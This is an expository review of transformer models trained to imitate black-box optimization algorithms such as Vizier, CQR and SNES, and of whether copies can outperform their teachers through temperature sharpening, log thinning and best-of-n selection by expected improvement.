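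Evolution strategies have more internal state. They maintain a bell-shaped distribution over the search space, with a center and a width for each input. In every generation, they draw a population of candidates from the distribution, evaluate them, and shift the distribution toward the better ones. They may also keep running averages of earlier shifts. A log of candidates and values doesn't directly record the distribution or these averages. Klein and colleagues left out CMA-ES, a well-known evolution strategy, because it usually needs more than 100 trials to become competitive. They add that including such methods would require a log format that can represent the state of a population.

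Lange, Tian and Tang (2024), in *Evolution Transformer*, had already built a model that receives this state as input. It sees the candidates, their values, and statistics about the teacher's distribution, and it predicts the next center and width rather than the next candidate. The training loss is the KL divergence between the copy's new distribution and the teacher's. For a single input it is

½ [σ_c² / σ_t² + log(σ_t² / σ_c²) + (μ_t − μ_c)² / σ_t² − 1],

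where μ is the center and σ the width, with c for the copy and t for the teacher. If the widths agree and the centers are half a width apart, the loss is 0.125. If the centers agree and the copy's distribution is half as wide as it should be, the loss is 0.32. An ordinary log would show the model only the candidates that the teacher happened to draw, whereas this loss compares it with the whole distribution.

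Lange and colleagues trained a network with about 300,000 parameters to copy four types of teacher on functions with five inputs. When they removed parts of the network's input, they found that it needed the statistics about the distribution to copy three of the teachers (SNES, Sep-CMA-ES and OpenAI-ES). This is direct evidence that a list of candidates and values alone can be too little to learn from.

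They also tested the SNES copy for properties that a good evolution strategy should have. On a function that returned random values, its center did not drift. When they shifted the optimum of a simple function, the copy found it. On a steady slope, the copy widened its distribution, which let it move faster. As evidence of faithful copying, these checks fall between comparing proposals and comparing scores. They can reveal a specific fault in how the copy searches, but a policy quite unlike SNES could also pass them.

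The SNES copy was competitive at tuning neural networks that control simulated robots, a task very different from the small functions it had trained on. Lange and colleagues then adjusted the copy's parameters to get better results rather than to match SNES more closely. It quickly improved on functions like those in its training data but became much worse at tuning neural networks. They also trained the network without a teacher, using the best runs from slightly altered versions of itself, but its performance on one control task rose and then fell.

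Random search is entirely random, yet it is among the easiest teachers to copy because its distribution never changes. CQR is harder to copy because its distribution depends on the history. It picks the candidate with the best random draw, and the log records which candidate it picked but not how close the others came. The model may never see the same history twice, so it must infer the probabilities from single choices made after similar histories.

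Many Bayesian optimizers solve a second optimization problem to choose each proposal, so a small change in the history can cause a large change in the proposal. Vizier fits its Gaussian process to the trials, then uses a variant of Eagle Strategy to find the point with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the prediction plus 1.8 times the uncertainty. Suppose one candidate has a prediction of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.06, and another, on the far side of the search space, has 0.61 and 0.11. Both score 0.808, so if a new trial shifts the first prediction by 0.001, the direction of that shift determines which candidate Vizier proposes.

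A difference this small can disappear when the program rounds measured values to 1,000 levels. The model would then have to divide its probability between two distant points, even though Vizier would clearly choose one of them. This may partly explain why Vizier was the one teacher that OptFormer copied imperfectly, although Chen and colleagues attribute the result only to the algorithm's complexity.

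A good copy of such a teacher could save time, since the model takes no longer to imitate an elaborate algorithm than a simple one. The largest BBO-Pile model needs about half a second per proposal on a high-end graphics processor. According to Klein and colleagues, this is about twice as fast as the original CQR on an ordinary processor, though the comparison is rough because the hardware differs.

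Some teachers are harder to copy over long runs than others. Regularized evolution's population is the last 25 trials, which take up 525 tokens with 18 hyperparameters and fit easily into OptFormer's training window. Vizier fits its Gaussian process to every trial, but the window holds only 48 trials of this size. To save memory, Evolution Transformer also receives only the most recent generations (five in the tests that Lange and colleagues ran during training), so its copies of teachers with a long memory depend on the running averages in the input. The tree-search copies also held up when Kim and colleagues made the tasks somewhat harder than in training, but they became less reliable as the difference grew. The team suspects that short context windows and limited model size caused this.

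Unfamiliar search spaces also make copying harder, but how much they differ from the training data seems to matter more than whether they are new. The largest model copied its teachers well on the CatBoost space. That space was absent from BBO-Pile's training data, but seven others from the same benchmark family were included. The mathematical functions had far fewer related search spaces in the training data, and the copies were worse. PD1 doesn't fit this pattern. Its search space was in the training data, with 20 tasks, but Klein and colleagues found no model size that copied the teachers closely on it.

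## Can a copied optimizer perform better than its teachers?

Chen and colleagues mention the performance bound in one sentence, to explain why they added a step in which OptFormer scores its own proposals. Klein and colleagues mention it at the end of their paper and add that a model would need further training after imitation to exceed its teachers. Neither paper proves the bound. It holds exactly for a perfect copy of a single teacher, but it is less clear whether it holds when there are several teachers, the copy is imperfect, or a program changes how it samples from the model.

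The same questions arise for the behavioral bound, the separate claim that a copy will rarely propose what its teachers would rarely propose.

### Perfect copies

A run alternates between the optimizer's proposals and the task's answers, so its probability is a product of two kinds of terms:

P(run) = π(x₁) f(y₁ | x₁) × π(x₂ | h₁) f(y₂ | x₂) × … × π(x_T | h_T−1) f(y_T | x_T).

T is the number of trials, π(x | h) is the probability that the policy proposes x after history h, and f(y | x) is the probability that the task returns the value y for x. The task determines f, so f is the same for the teacher and the copy. If the copy also has the teacher's π after every history, the product for each possible run is the same for both. The copy then has the teacher's average score, spread between runs, and chance of finding a good setting within 20 trials.

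A perfect copy performs exactly as well as its teacher. Errors in copying often lower performance, as OptFormer's one visible error did in its copy of Vizier, but they don't always, although Chen and colleagues' "at best" suggests they do. Suppose a bug makes an optimizer repeat an earlier trial one time in ten. On a task without noise these repeats are wasted, so a model too small to learn this behavior would search slightly better than its teacher.

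### Several teachers

If the logs are labeled by teacher, a user can ask the model to imitate the best one. If the logs are unlabeled, like the Vizier records, a model that imitates them perfectly averages the teachers' policies, giving more weight to those that better fit the history so far.

If two teachers each produced half of the logged runs, and one only tries low learning rates while the other only tries high ones, a perfect copy starts with a low rate half the time. After a low start, all the weight is on the first teacher, so the copy keeps the rate low for the rest of the run. Half of its runs look like the first teacher's and half like the second's, just as in the logs. With any set of teachers that worked on the same tasks, the copy behaves as if it picked a teacher at random before each run and followed it to the end.

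Its average score is therefore the weighted average of the teachers' scores. If three teachers score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 and supply equal numbers of runs, the copy scores

(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.85.

The copied optimizer beats its worst teacher and falls 0.10 short of its best. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a one-step version of this result, in which a model imitates several experts who each answer single questions. Average reward is linear in the answer probabilities, so a model that mixes the experts' answers scores their average and can never beat the best of them. They note that their proof needs every expert to be equally likely to answer every question, and that a model might do better without this condition.

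In optimization, the condition fails if the logs pair each task with an algorithm that suits it. Klein and colleagues counted how many of each algorithm's trials landed in the best tenth of settings. HEBO reached 83.8% on a neural-network tuning task, compared with 76.7% for CQR, but only 48.7% on an architecture-search task, where CQR reached 80.2%. CQR had the highest average of the six teachers over both tasks, at 78.5%. A perfect copy trained on only HEBO's runs from the first task and only CQR's from the second would average 82.0%, more than any single teacher. The copy could use the search space to determine which policy to follow. If the two tasks looked alike at the start, it could not reliably pick the better policy in the early trials, and some or all of the gain would disappear.

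If the process that made the logs includes the choice of algorithm, such a copy still only matches that process. The performance bound applies to this combined teacher, but the copy can outperform each algorithm in it. BBO-Pile doesn't match algorithms to tasks in this way, because every optimizer ran equally often on every task. Keeping only the best teacher's runs on each task would create such matches, but it would use the scores to select the data. Klein and colleagues list automatic choice of strategy among the abilities that would require training after imitation. Filtering the runs this way might achieve part of this during imitation, if the model could also recognize which teacher suits an unfamiliar search space.

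### Imperfect copies

Real copies match their teachers only approximately. To limit the effect on scores, one can first measure how far apart the two distributions over whole runs are. In the KL divergence between them, the task's f terms cancel, since both distributions contain the same ones. What remains is a sum over trials:

D_run = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T,

where d_t is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the copy's distributions for trial t, averaged over the histories that the teacher produces. Mathematicians call this the chain rule for KL divergence. It fits behavior cloning well, because the average loss on the teacher's choices equals the teacher's own unpredictability plus exactly this divergence.

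A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in average score. For any score that always lies between 0 and 1,

|teacher's average − copy's average| ≤ √(D_run / 2).

With 100 trials and a divergence of 0.01 nats per trial, D_run is 1 and the gap is at most √0.5, or about 0.71, which is a weak guarantee. With 0.0001 nats per trial, D_run is 0.01 and the limit falls to about 0.07. Because of the square root, the divergence must be 100 times smaller to make the limit ten times smaller.

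The guarantee covers the copy's own runs, even though it uses divergence measured only on the teacher's histories. This is because a copy that rarely departs from its teacher rarely reaches a history the teacher wouldn't have produced, and the formula allows for the worst possible result when it does. But the guarantee holds only for tasks like those used to measure the divergence. On a new kind of task the copy may diverge much more, as the curves for BBO-Pile's held-out mathematical functions suggest.

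Pinsker's inequality limits gains as well as losses. Suppose a run's score is 1 if the optimizer makes the right choice at one early trial and 0 otherwise, and everything else is the same for teacher and copy. The teacher chooses correctly 40% of the time and the copy 60%. The copy scores 0.2 higher, and the divergence is

0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.6) + 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.081 nats.

The inequality allows a gap of up to 0.201 for this divergence, so the example nearly reaches the limit. If the two policies were swapped, the copy would score 0.2 lower at the same divergence. A copy can therefore behave much like its teacher, with both options common under both policies, and still score very differently. The inequality gives only the largest possible gap. The actual gap can be far smaller, as with the tree-search copies in the previous section, which had high divergences but matching scores.

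BBO-Pile's published losses are too high for this formula to be useful. The largest model ended about 0.02 nats per token above the fitted floor. If only one token per trial had that excess, 100 trials would total about 2.3 nats, and the formula's limit would be 1.07, which is more than the whole scale. This calculation is crude because the floor is uncertain and the loss also counts tokens outside the policy. Still, the best evidence that these copies perform like their teachers comes from running both.

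### Do small errors build up?

Researchers who study imitation in robotics have long worried that one mistake leads to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from imitation errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a copy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 per step in situations it knows from the teacher, but its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations, where it fails at every step. Over 100 steps, it makes a mistake in about 10% of runs, on average halfway through, so it fails at about five steps per run. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the average would be 0.1. When the task is twice as long, the copy is about twice as likely to make a mistake and has about twice as many steps left when it does, so the number of failed steps roughly quadruples.

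Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach a more favorable conclusion for copies trained with the log loss, the −log p loss of OptFormer and BBO-Pile. Like the chain-rule calculation, their analysis compares whole runs rather than separate steps. For a teacher without randomness, the expected shortfall is at most of the order of

R × log|Π| / n,

where R is the range of the total score, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent and n is the number of logged runs. The length of a run does not appear. The older analysis multiplies this expression by T, so for 100 trials it would ask for a hundred times as many runs to give the same guarantee.

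Their result assumes that the model uses the same parameters at every step, which transformers do, and that the teacher is among the policies the model can represent. OptFormer does not meet the second condition when its teacher uses every past trial and the run is too long to fit in the training window.

Whether longer runs make copying harder also depends on how the search is scored. A final score on a 0-to-1 scale has a fixed range, so longer runs need not make copying harder. Summed regret has a range that grows with the number of trials, T, so the limit grows in proportion to T even for a predictable teacher. Most teachers in this literature are random, and for these Foster and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed under a summed score can still grow with the square of the run length.

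The number of runs can grow more slowly if mistakes are easy to recover from, as they often are in black-box optimization. An optimizer that wastes a trial can still choose the next one sensibly. One exception is a result so bad that it stretches the scale of the measured values, making good trials harder to tell apart for the rest of the run.

Foster and colleagues also trained models to copy reinforcement-learning agents that controlled a simulated walking robot or played the Atari game BeamRider, varying the task length. For a given number of teacher runs, the gap between the copy's performance and its teacher's did not depend on task length for the robot, and it shrank slightly in longer games. Length also made little difference in simplified language-generation tests, though those results were less clear.

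Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction. In later versions of this idea, the learner runs by itself and the teacher provides the action it would have taken in each situation. This is often feasible with optimization algorithms, because the teacher is a program that can propose a next trial for almost any history. It isn't possible for the old Vizier records, because nobody knows which program to query. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the teacher in this way can't improve on plain imitation with the log loss. These results limit how much worse a copy can perform than its teacher, but they don't rule out that it performs better.

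### Sampling only the likeliest choices

The program can sharpen the copy's probabilities before sampling by lowering a setting called temperature, written τ. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same, as in the sampling described so far. At τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Near zero, the program almost always picks the likeliest option. Sharpening needs no reward and no estimate of how good an option is.

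Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at low temperature can make a copy better than all its teachers. Suppose one expert chooses the right action with probability 0.45 and otherwise makes one particular mistake, while a second expert is right equally often but makes a different mistake. A model trained on both gives 0.45 to the right action and 0.275 to each mistake. Sampled normally, it is right 45% of the time, like the experts, but at a temperature near zero it is almost always right. Lowering the temperature removes the experts' separate errors because they agree on the right action more than on any wrong one. This also works with a single teacher that takes the best action but sometimes acts at random instead.

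To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a public chess website. The source data held about a billion games from 2023, but each model trained only on games between players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the games as text, without a board, and had to learn the rules from them. The team then had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

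At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform its teachers. In games against the weakest Stockfish, lowering the 1000 model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average estimated chance of winning after a move from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if a lower temperature mainly helps the model avoid blunders.

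Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its teachers were too similar. If strong players make the same mistakes, the vote doesn't remove those mistakes. In positions that occurred more than a hundred times, the players' moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating limits. But this comparison includes only three datasets and mostly covers openings and endgames, since few middle-game positions recur. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size can't play any better without the board position as input, since all three models stopped at about the same strength.

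The chess result breaks the performance bound but keeps the behavioral bound on single moves, because the model plays what its teachers were most likely to play. Over a whole game, however, a player who blunders on one move in ten gets through 40 moves without a blunder only 1.5% of the time. A copy that never blunders would therefore play games that its teachers almost never played, even though they often made the individual moves. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

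Optimizers are a harder case for this method than chess players because much of the randomness in a search algorithm is deliberate. CQR relies on random draws to explore, and a copy that always proposed the most likely winner would explore less. Exploring less might help when few trials remain but hurt when many remain.

Temperature also works on one token at a time, which can distort a proposal. Take hill climbing, which changes one random setting per trial, on a task with four continuous settings. A perfect copy leaves the first setting unchanged with probability 3/4. It leaves the second unchanged with probability 2/3 if the first was unchanged, and the third with probability 1/2 if the first two were. Even for the third setting, the old value is the most likely token, because the other half of the probability is spread over many possible new values. Near zero temperature, the copy would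 therefore keep the first three settings in every trial and change only the fourth. It would be a much worse optimizer than its teacher, even though each token it chose was the teacher's most likely choice.

With unlabeled logs, sampling at low temperature favors the most predictable teacher, which isn't necessarily the best. Suppose half the logs come from grid search, which has only one possible next point, and half from a good Bayesian method that spreads its proposals over a hundred points. At the start of a run, the model assigns the grid point a probability of about 0.5 and each of the others about 0.005, so a low temperature favors grid search. Favoring the most common choice works when the points teachers agree on are good ones, but different optimizers can reach equally good results without ever proposing the same point.

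### Leaving out part of the record

Changing the logs is another way to make an imitator outperform its teacher. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning algorithms as teachers. Such an algorithm gradually adjusts an agent's network so that the agent earns more reward over repeated attempts at a task, called episodes. Laskin and colleagues recorded this process on many tasks, from the first clumsy episodes to the last skillful ones, and trained a transformer to predict the agent's next action from the episodes before it. On a new task, the transformer improved without any change to its parameters by using its own earlier episodes as input, as OptFormer does with its earlier trials.

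In one task, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares, with a reward of 1 for each. The key and door can be placed in 6,561 ways, so the agent has to explore. The transformer learned new tasks of this kind from much less experience than its teacher, the A3C algorithm.

Part of the reason was how the team recorded the runs. The teacher used 100 agents at once to train the same network, so the log of each agent showed progress that came from the experience of all 100. From these logs, the transformer learned to imitate a single agent that improved very quickly.

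The team then tried a teacher with only one agent. They ran it for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 key-and-door tasks and trained the transformer on every tenth episode, or 200 per task. In these thinned logs, the agent improves as much from one episode to the next as it actually did over ten. A transformer trained to predict the logs must reproduce this faster improvement, and it did learn much faster than its teacher, but its final performance was a little lower than the teacher's.

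This doesn't contradict the result for perfect copies, because the thinned logs represent an imaginary teacher that learns ten times as fast as the real one. The behavioral bound fails more plainly here than in chess, because the copy changes its behavior more from one episode to the next than its teacher normally would.

Thinning has a limit because the teacher also learned from the deleted episodes. If the key's position became clear only in a deleted episode, the log shows an agent that suddenly walks straight to the key, with nothing to explain how it knew the position. Thinning works when the remaining episodes contain enough information to justify the improvement, which is plausible for an algorithm that adjusts a network in many small steps and learns slowly from its experience. Laskin and colleagues also trained transformers on expert episodes alone, which leaves out all of the learning.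 In most settings these models failed to explore or improve on new tasks.

The transformer also needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a near-optimal algorithm, and it needed many different training tasks. On the key-and-door problem, models trained on 18 tasks or fewer showed no learning on new tasks, and the best models had trained on 1,212 and 2,424.

*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), which modifies the method to make it more stable and less dependent on data, names two further difficulties. Producing the logs requires training thousands of reinforcement-learning agents, and the model's ability to learn from context can fade as its training continues. Long tasks are also a problem because several episodes must fit into the model's context, which Laskin and colleagues called their main limitation. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm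 Distillation* (2026) turns to a recurrent version of the method.

For black-box optimization, the benefit of thinning would depend on how many trials the teacher wastes. A Bayesian optimizer wastes few, since it uses every trial to choose the next. If someone deleted nine of every ten trials from its log, the remaining trials would move to a good region without the evidence that led there, and a copy could at most learn where good regions usually are on such tasks. Hill climbing wastes more, because it keeps no record of failed changes and may try them again. A copy could in principle learn to skip those failures. But the hill climber also used the deleted trials to find which changes helped, so a copy that tried to make ten trials' worth of progress in one step would often have to guess the direction. Logs from several parallel workers may be more promising. If the workers share their results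 but each worker's trials are recorded separately, each record shows a faster search than one worker could achieve alone, as in Laskin and colleagues' first experiment. The copy would still lack the other workers' results, so its gain would depend on how much of the search it could reconstruct from its own results.

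## What changes when the model scores its own proposals?

OptFormer can estimate how good its own proposals are, because it learned to predict the value of each trial as well as its settings. Chen and colleagues use these predictions to choose among several proposals before each real evaluation, and call this method OptFormer (EI), after expected improvement. Lowering the temperature and thinning the logs can also improve a copy, but neither requires such an estimate.

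### Choosing one proposal out of a hundred

For each trial, the program gives the model the history so far, with Vizier as the named teacher, and samples 100 complete proposals from the imitated policy. It then runs the model on each proposal to get the probability of each possible value token that could come next. It uses these probabilities to compute the proposal's EI, which here is the average number of levels by which the value would exceed the best so far. The program evaluates the function at the proposal with the highest EI, adds the result to the history and discards the other 99 proposals.

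Suppose the worst accuracy so far is 0.55, at token 200, and the best is 0.75, at token 800. For proposal A, the model predicts 780 with probability 0.9 and 830 with probability 0.1. For proposal B, it predicts 500 with probability 0.7 and 900 with probability 0.3. A has the higher average, 785 versus 620, but its expected improvement (EI) over 800 is 0.1 × 30 = 3 levels, while B's is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the program submits B. Each level represents the same difference in accuracy, so ranking proposals by EI in levels gives the same order as ranking them by EI in accuracy.

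EI favors high values, which the training loss never did, so the optimizer now departs from its teacher wherever the model predicts that another choice would do better. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer looks for the highest acquisition score in the whole search space, but OptFormer (EI) compares only the 100 points that its imitation of Vizier proposed. Chen and colleagues liken this to BCQ, a reinforcement learning method that learns from logs and considers only actions like those in the logs.

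### How accurate are the value predictions?

The choice can only be as good as the predictions behind it. Chen and colleagues tested the predictions separately from the optimizer. For each test function, they sampled up to 200 random trials and had the model predict the value of the last one from the others. They compared its predictions with those of the Gaussian process from their own Bayesian baseline.

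| | Gaussian process | OptFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, Vizier user functions (higher is better) | 0.83 | 2.12 |
| Log-likelihood, HPO-B (higher is better) | 4.03 | 6.16 |
| Calibration error, Vizier user functions (lower is better) | 5.34% | 1.11% |
| Calibration error, HPO-B (lower is better) | 2.39% | 1.89% |

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density a model assigned to the true value. A difference of 1.29 on the user functions means OptFormer typically assigned the true value about 3.6 times the density that the Gaussian process did. On HPO-B, the factor is about 8.4.

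Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from how often it is right. If a model is 70% confident in each of 100 predictions and 60 of them are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues divided the range of values into 100 intervals, grouped the predictions by confidence and averaged the gaps. OptFormer's calibration advantage is large on the user functions and small on HPO-B.

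A Gaussian process has only the trials from the current function to go on, while OptFormer has also trained on hundreds of thousands of other tuning tasks. That training can help OptFormer even on the user functions, which might have been expected to suit the Gaussian process because each is itself a Gaussian process that the team fitted to a user's records. The team used validation data to adjust the temperature of OptFormer's value predictions, to 1.1 for the user functions and 1.5 for HPO-B. A temperature above 1 flattens a distribution, so the unadjusted predictions were too confident.

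The test may slightly favor OptFormer because the range used to scale the values includes the value to be predicted. Chen and colleagues truncated the Gaussian process's predictions to the same range to make the comparison fairer. However, if the last value is a new high or low, the earlier values leave a gap at one end of the scale, which OptFormer could learn to detect but a truncated Gaussian process could not. Among random trials, the probability of a new high or low at trial t is 2/t, which is 20% at the tenth trial and 1% at the two-hundredth, so this advantage is unlikely to explain differences this large.

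A low average error also doesn't guarantee good choices. Expected improvement (EI) depends only on the part of the predicted distribution above the best value so far, which is often a thin tail. And when a program picks the highest of 100 imperfect scores, it tends to pick an overestimate. The test used random trials that were not selected by score, so it cannot measure the size of this bias.

### Does it beat Vizier?

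OptFormer (EI) had the best average score of all the methods tested, including Vizier, on both main benchmarks (the 16 user functions and the 86 HPO-B tasks). The imitated policy had trailed Vizier, so the scoring step more than made up the shortfall.

On HPO-B, the baselines also included ABLR, FSBO and HyperBO, which transfer knowledge from earlier tasks. Each learns from other tasks with the same hyperparameters, so none works on the user functions, where every task has its own search space. HyperBO did well in early trials and had a good overall average, but that average came from doing very well on some search spaces. When Chen and colleagues counted the tasks on which each method passed the median of all the methods' results at trial 50, HyperBO succeeded on relatively few. OptFormer (EI) did well on both the average and this count.

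The advantage over Vizier was less uniform on tasks further from the training data. OptFormer (EI) was comparable to Vizier or better on most of the five BBOB function types held out of training. It also performed about as well as Vizier or better on an architecture-search benchmark and on the learning-rate schedule of a ResNet-50 image classifier. The ResNet-50 test used real training runs instead of a fitted function.

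These results are the clearest evidence against the performance bound for OptFormer as a whole. They don't contradict what Chen and colleagues wrote about behavior cloning, which concerned only the imitated policy. They do count against Klein and colleagues' view that a model needs further training to exceed its teachers, since OptFormer (EI) needed none. The BBO-Pile models also predict values, so someone could add the same scoring step to them, but Klein and colleagues leave methods that use more computation per proposal to future work.

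### Where the gain comes from

Chen and colleagues changed one component of OptFormer (EI) at a time and measured the effect on HPO-B.

In the first experiment, random search replaced the copy of Vizier, so the model scored 100 random points. This beat plain random search, so the value predictions are useful by themselves, but it did worse than the full method. Random points are rarely good when there are many hyperparameters. If a fifth of each hyperparameter's range is good, about four in 100 random points will have good values for two hyperparameters, but the chance that any of the 100 has good values for six is about 0.6%. A copy of Vizier proposes points near earlier good results, so the model has better candidates to choose from.

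The experiment does not show whether restricting the search to Vizier-like proposals helps in itself. Testing this would require searching the whole space for the highest EI under the same model and comparing the results. An unrestricted search might find better points, or points where the model's predictions are badly wrong. Scoring 100 random points does not test either possibility well.

Removing most of the metadata hurt OptFormer (EI) but not the imitated policy. The names and ranges of hyperparameters therefore seem to matter mainly for predicting values. This is plausible, because someone who knows that a setting is a learning rate can guess how accuracy will respond to it before seeing any trials. Even without this information, the scoring step improved on the imitated policy.

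To test the effect of the training data, the team trained a separate model on each of the three sets of runs. With EI selection, the model trained on HPO-B runs did best on HPO-B tasks, followed by the one trained on Vizier users' records and then the one trained on BBOB's synthetic functions. After 100 trials, the model trained on users' records roughly matched the best transfer method, even though it had never trained on HPO-B. Training on all three sets worked slightly better than training on HPO-B alone. This experiment can't separate the effects of the model's two uses, since changing the training data changes both the candidates and the predictions. The model trained only on users' records also had no Vizier label to follow.

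The choice of acquisition function mattered least. Besides EI, Chen and colleagues tried the probability of any improvement, the 90th percentile of the predicted distribution, and a single random draw from that distribution. All four clearly improved on the imitated policy. EI did best, but the four differed little compared with their lead over that policy. The 90th percentile found good settings as quickly as EI at first but then stopped improving, which the team takes as a sign that it explores less. The other two improved more slowly but kept improving.

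Together, the ablations suggest that the gain comes from combining good candidates with good value predictions, and hardly at all from the details of EI.

### How far can selection move the policy?

When the model scores its own proposals, its performance is no longer bounded by that of the algorithm it imitates. The candidates still come from the model's imitation of that algorithm, though, which limits how far the new policy can move from the imitated one on any single trial.

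Suppose the imitated policy makes a certain proposal with probability p. The program can only submit it if it appears among the 100 candidates, and the probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)^100 ≤ 100p.

The limit holds however the program scores the candidates and chooses among them. A proposal that the copy would make once in 10,000 trials has at most a 1-in-100 chance of being submitted, and the program never submits a proposal to which the copy gives a probability of zero.

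Programs often choose among a language model's answers in the same way, by sampling n of them and keeping the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities for this procedure, assuming that no two options have the same score. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a given proposal, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower, so that F − F⁻ = p. The program submits the proposal exactly when all n draws score no higher and at least one of them equals it, which has probability

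Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

If the highest-scoring proposal has a probability p of 0.001 on each draw, a program that makes 100 draws submits it with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, which is close to the limit of 100p, or 10%. The program almost never submits a proposal from the middle of the ranking, because it would do so only if none of the 100 draws scored higher. Proposals in the top 1% of the imitated policy's distribution make up 63% of submissions, and those in the top 5% make up 99.4%.

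The same reasoning limits the KL divergence. When every single proposal is very unlikely, one can describe a proposal by its rank u, which runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Under the imitated policy, all ranks are equally likely. After selection, the density at rank u is n uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence of the new policy from the imitated one is

∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

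For n = 100, this limit is 4.605 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats per trial. ZeroShotOpt, a later optimizer by Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2025), uses expected improvement (EI) to select from only four candidates, which lowers the limit to 0.64 nats.

Many papers on language models had used this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be far lower when the model has few options. With two options, each with probability 0.5, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws. For a perfect copy of grid search, the divergence is zero because all 100 candidates are the same point.

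The 3.6-nat figure is an average over what the new policy does. Earlier sections averaged over what the teacher does, and in that direction the limit is much higher. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as n − 1 − log n, which is 94.4 nats for 100 candidates. It is so high because selection almost eliminates low-scoring proposals that the copy makes all the time. The 3.6-nat figure is lower because the new policy rarely does anything that is extremely rare for the copy.

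Even 3.6 nats is a loose restriction. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in average score to √(3.6 / 2), or about 1.3, which is wider than the 0 to 1 scale itself. The divergence also accumulates over a run. After 100 trials it could reach about 360 nats, and the imitated policy would almost never produce a run in which most proposals came from its own top 1%. As with the chess models, some form of the behavioral bound holds for single steps but not for whole runs.

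It also applies only to the copy, not the teacher. If the copy wrongly gives a probability of 0.001 to a proposal Vizier would never make, and that proposal's predicted value happens to be high, the program could submit it almost one time in ten. Such errors are possible anywhere in the search space, because a transformer normally gives every valid token a nonzero probability.

A high score also does not guarantee a good result. Beirami and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring of n candidates outscores a fresh draw from the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. With 100 candidates that limit is about 99%, but it applies only to the scores used for selection. How often the selected candidate also has the higher measured value depends on how accurate the predictions are.

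### Looking more than one trial ahead

EI has another weakness, which better predictions would not fix. It scores a trial only by the improvement that trial might bring, not by how much the result would help in choosing later trials. With 50 trials left, a point that is unlikely to be good can still be worth evaluating if the result would show which half of the search space to explore.

Dery, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-step Planning for Automated Hyperparameter Optimization with OptFormer*, tried to take later trials into account. OptFormer suits this because it predicts both the proposals and their values. A program can sample a proposal, sample a value for it from the model's prediction, add both to the history as if the trial had taken place, and repeat. Each simulated run is called a rollout. With a Gaussian process, the program would have to update the model after every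 simulated value and search again for the next proposal. That computation, together with the number of possible futures, had limited most earlier planning methods to one or two steps.

Dery and colleagues started with the same 100 candidates as OptFormer (EI) and simulated one rollout of five trials from each. They ranked the rollouts by the highest value that appeared in them and kept the best 50. They then compared three ways to take one proposal from each remaining rollout:

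- First.50 takes the opening proposal, which is one of the original candidates.
- Max.50 takes the proposal with the highest simulated value.
- Last.50 takes the final proposal.

In each case, ordinary EI chose which of the 50 proposals to submit. On the 16 user functions, Max.50 and Last.50 ended up modestly better than OptFormer (EI), while First.50 did about the same. All of them beat Vizier.

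First.50 is the most direct test of planning, since it uses the simulated future only to choose among present options, and it gained almost nothing. Max.50 and Last.50 may have done better for reasons other than planning. Dery and colleagues suggest that their proposals are more varied, because they come from 50 different simulated histories rather than 100 draws from one history. Another possible explanation is that the copied algorithm proposes better points after more trials, even simulated ones. The ranking was also crude, because each candidate got only one rollout, and one lucky value can make a rollout look good.

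The team then replaced EI with a score that looks ahead more carefully. For each candidate, it simulated 64 rollouts, averaged the EI at each step and added up the averages:

score(x) = Σ (average EI at step i over the 64 rollouts), for i = 0, …, h − 1,

where h is the number of steps. This brought no significant improvement over Max.50 with ordinary EI. Dery and colleagues suggest that the candidates from Max.50 may already contain most of the useful information about the future.

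Rollouts of two to five trials worked best, and extending them to ten reduced performance. Each simulated value is a prediction that later proposals and values build on, so a rollout drifts further from the real outcome with each step. On the BBOB functions, planning performed little better than OptFormer (EI) at any stage, although the team had done only limited tuning there.

Planning seems to help other optimizers. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) tested rollouts of up to five steps on synthetic functions and hyperparameter tuning problems, using different models of the function. Methods that looked ahead generally outperformed their one-step versions. The small gains with OptFormer may therefore be due more to the quality of its simulated trials, or to how Dery and colleagues used them, than to planning itself.

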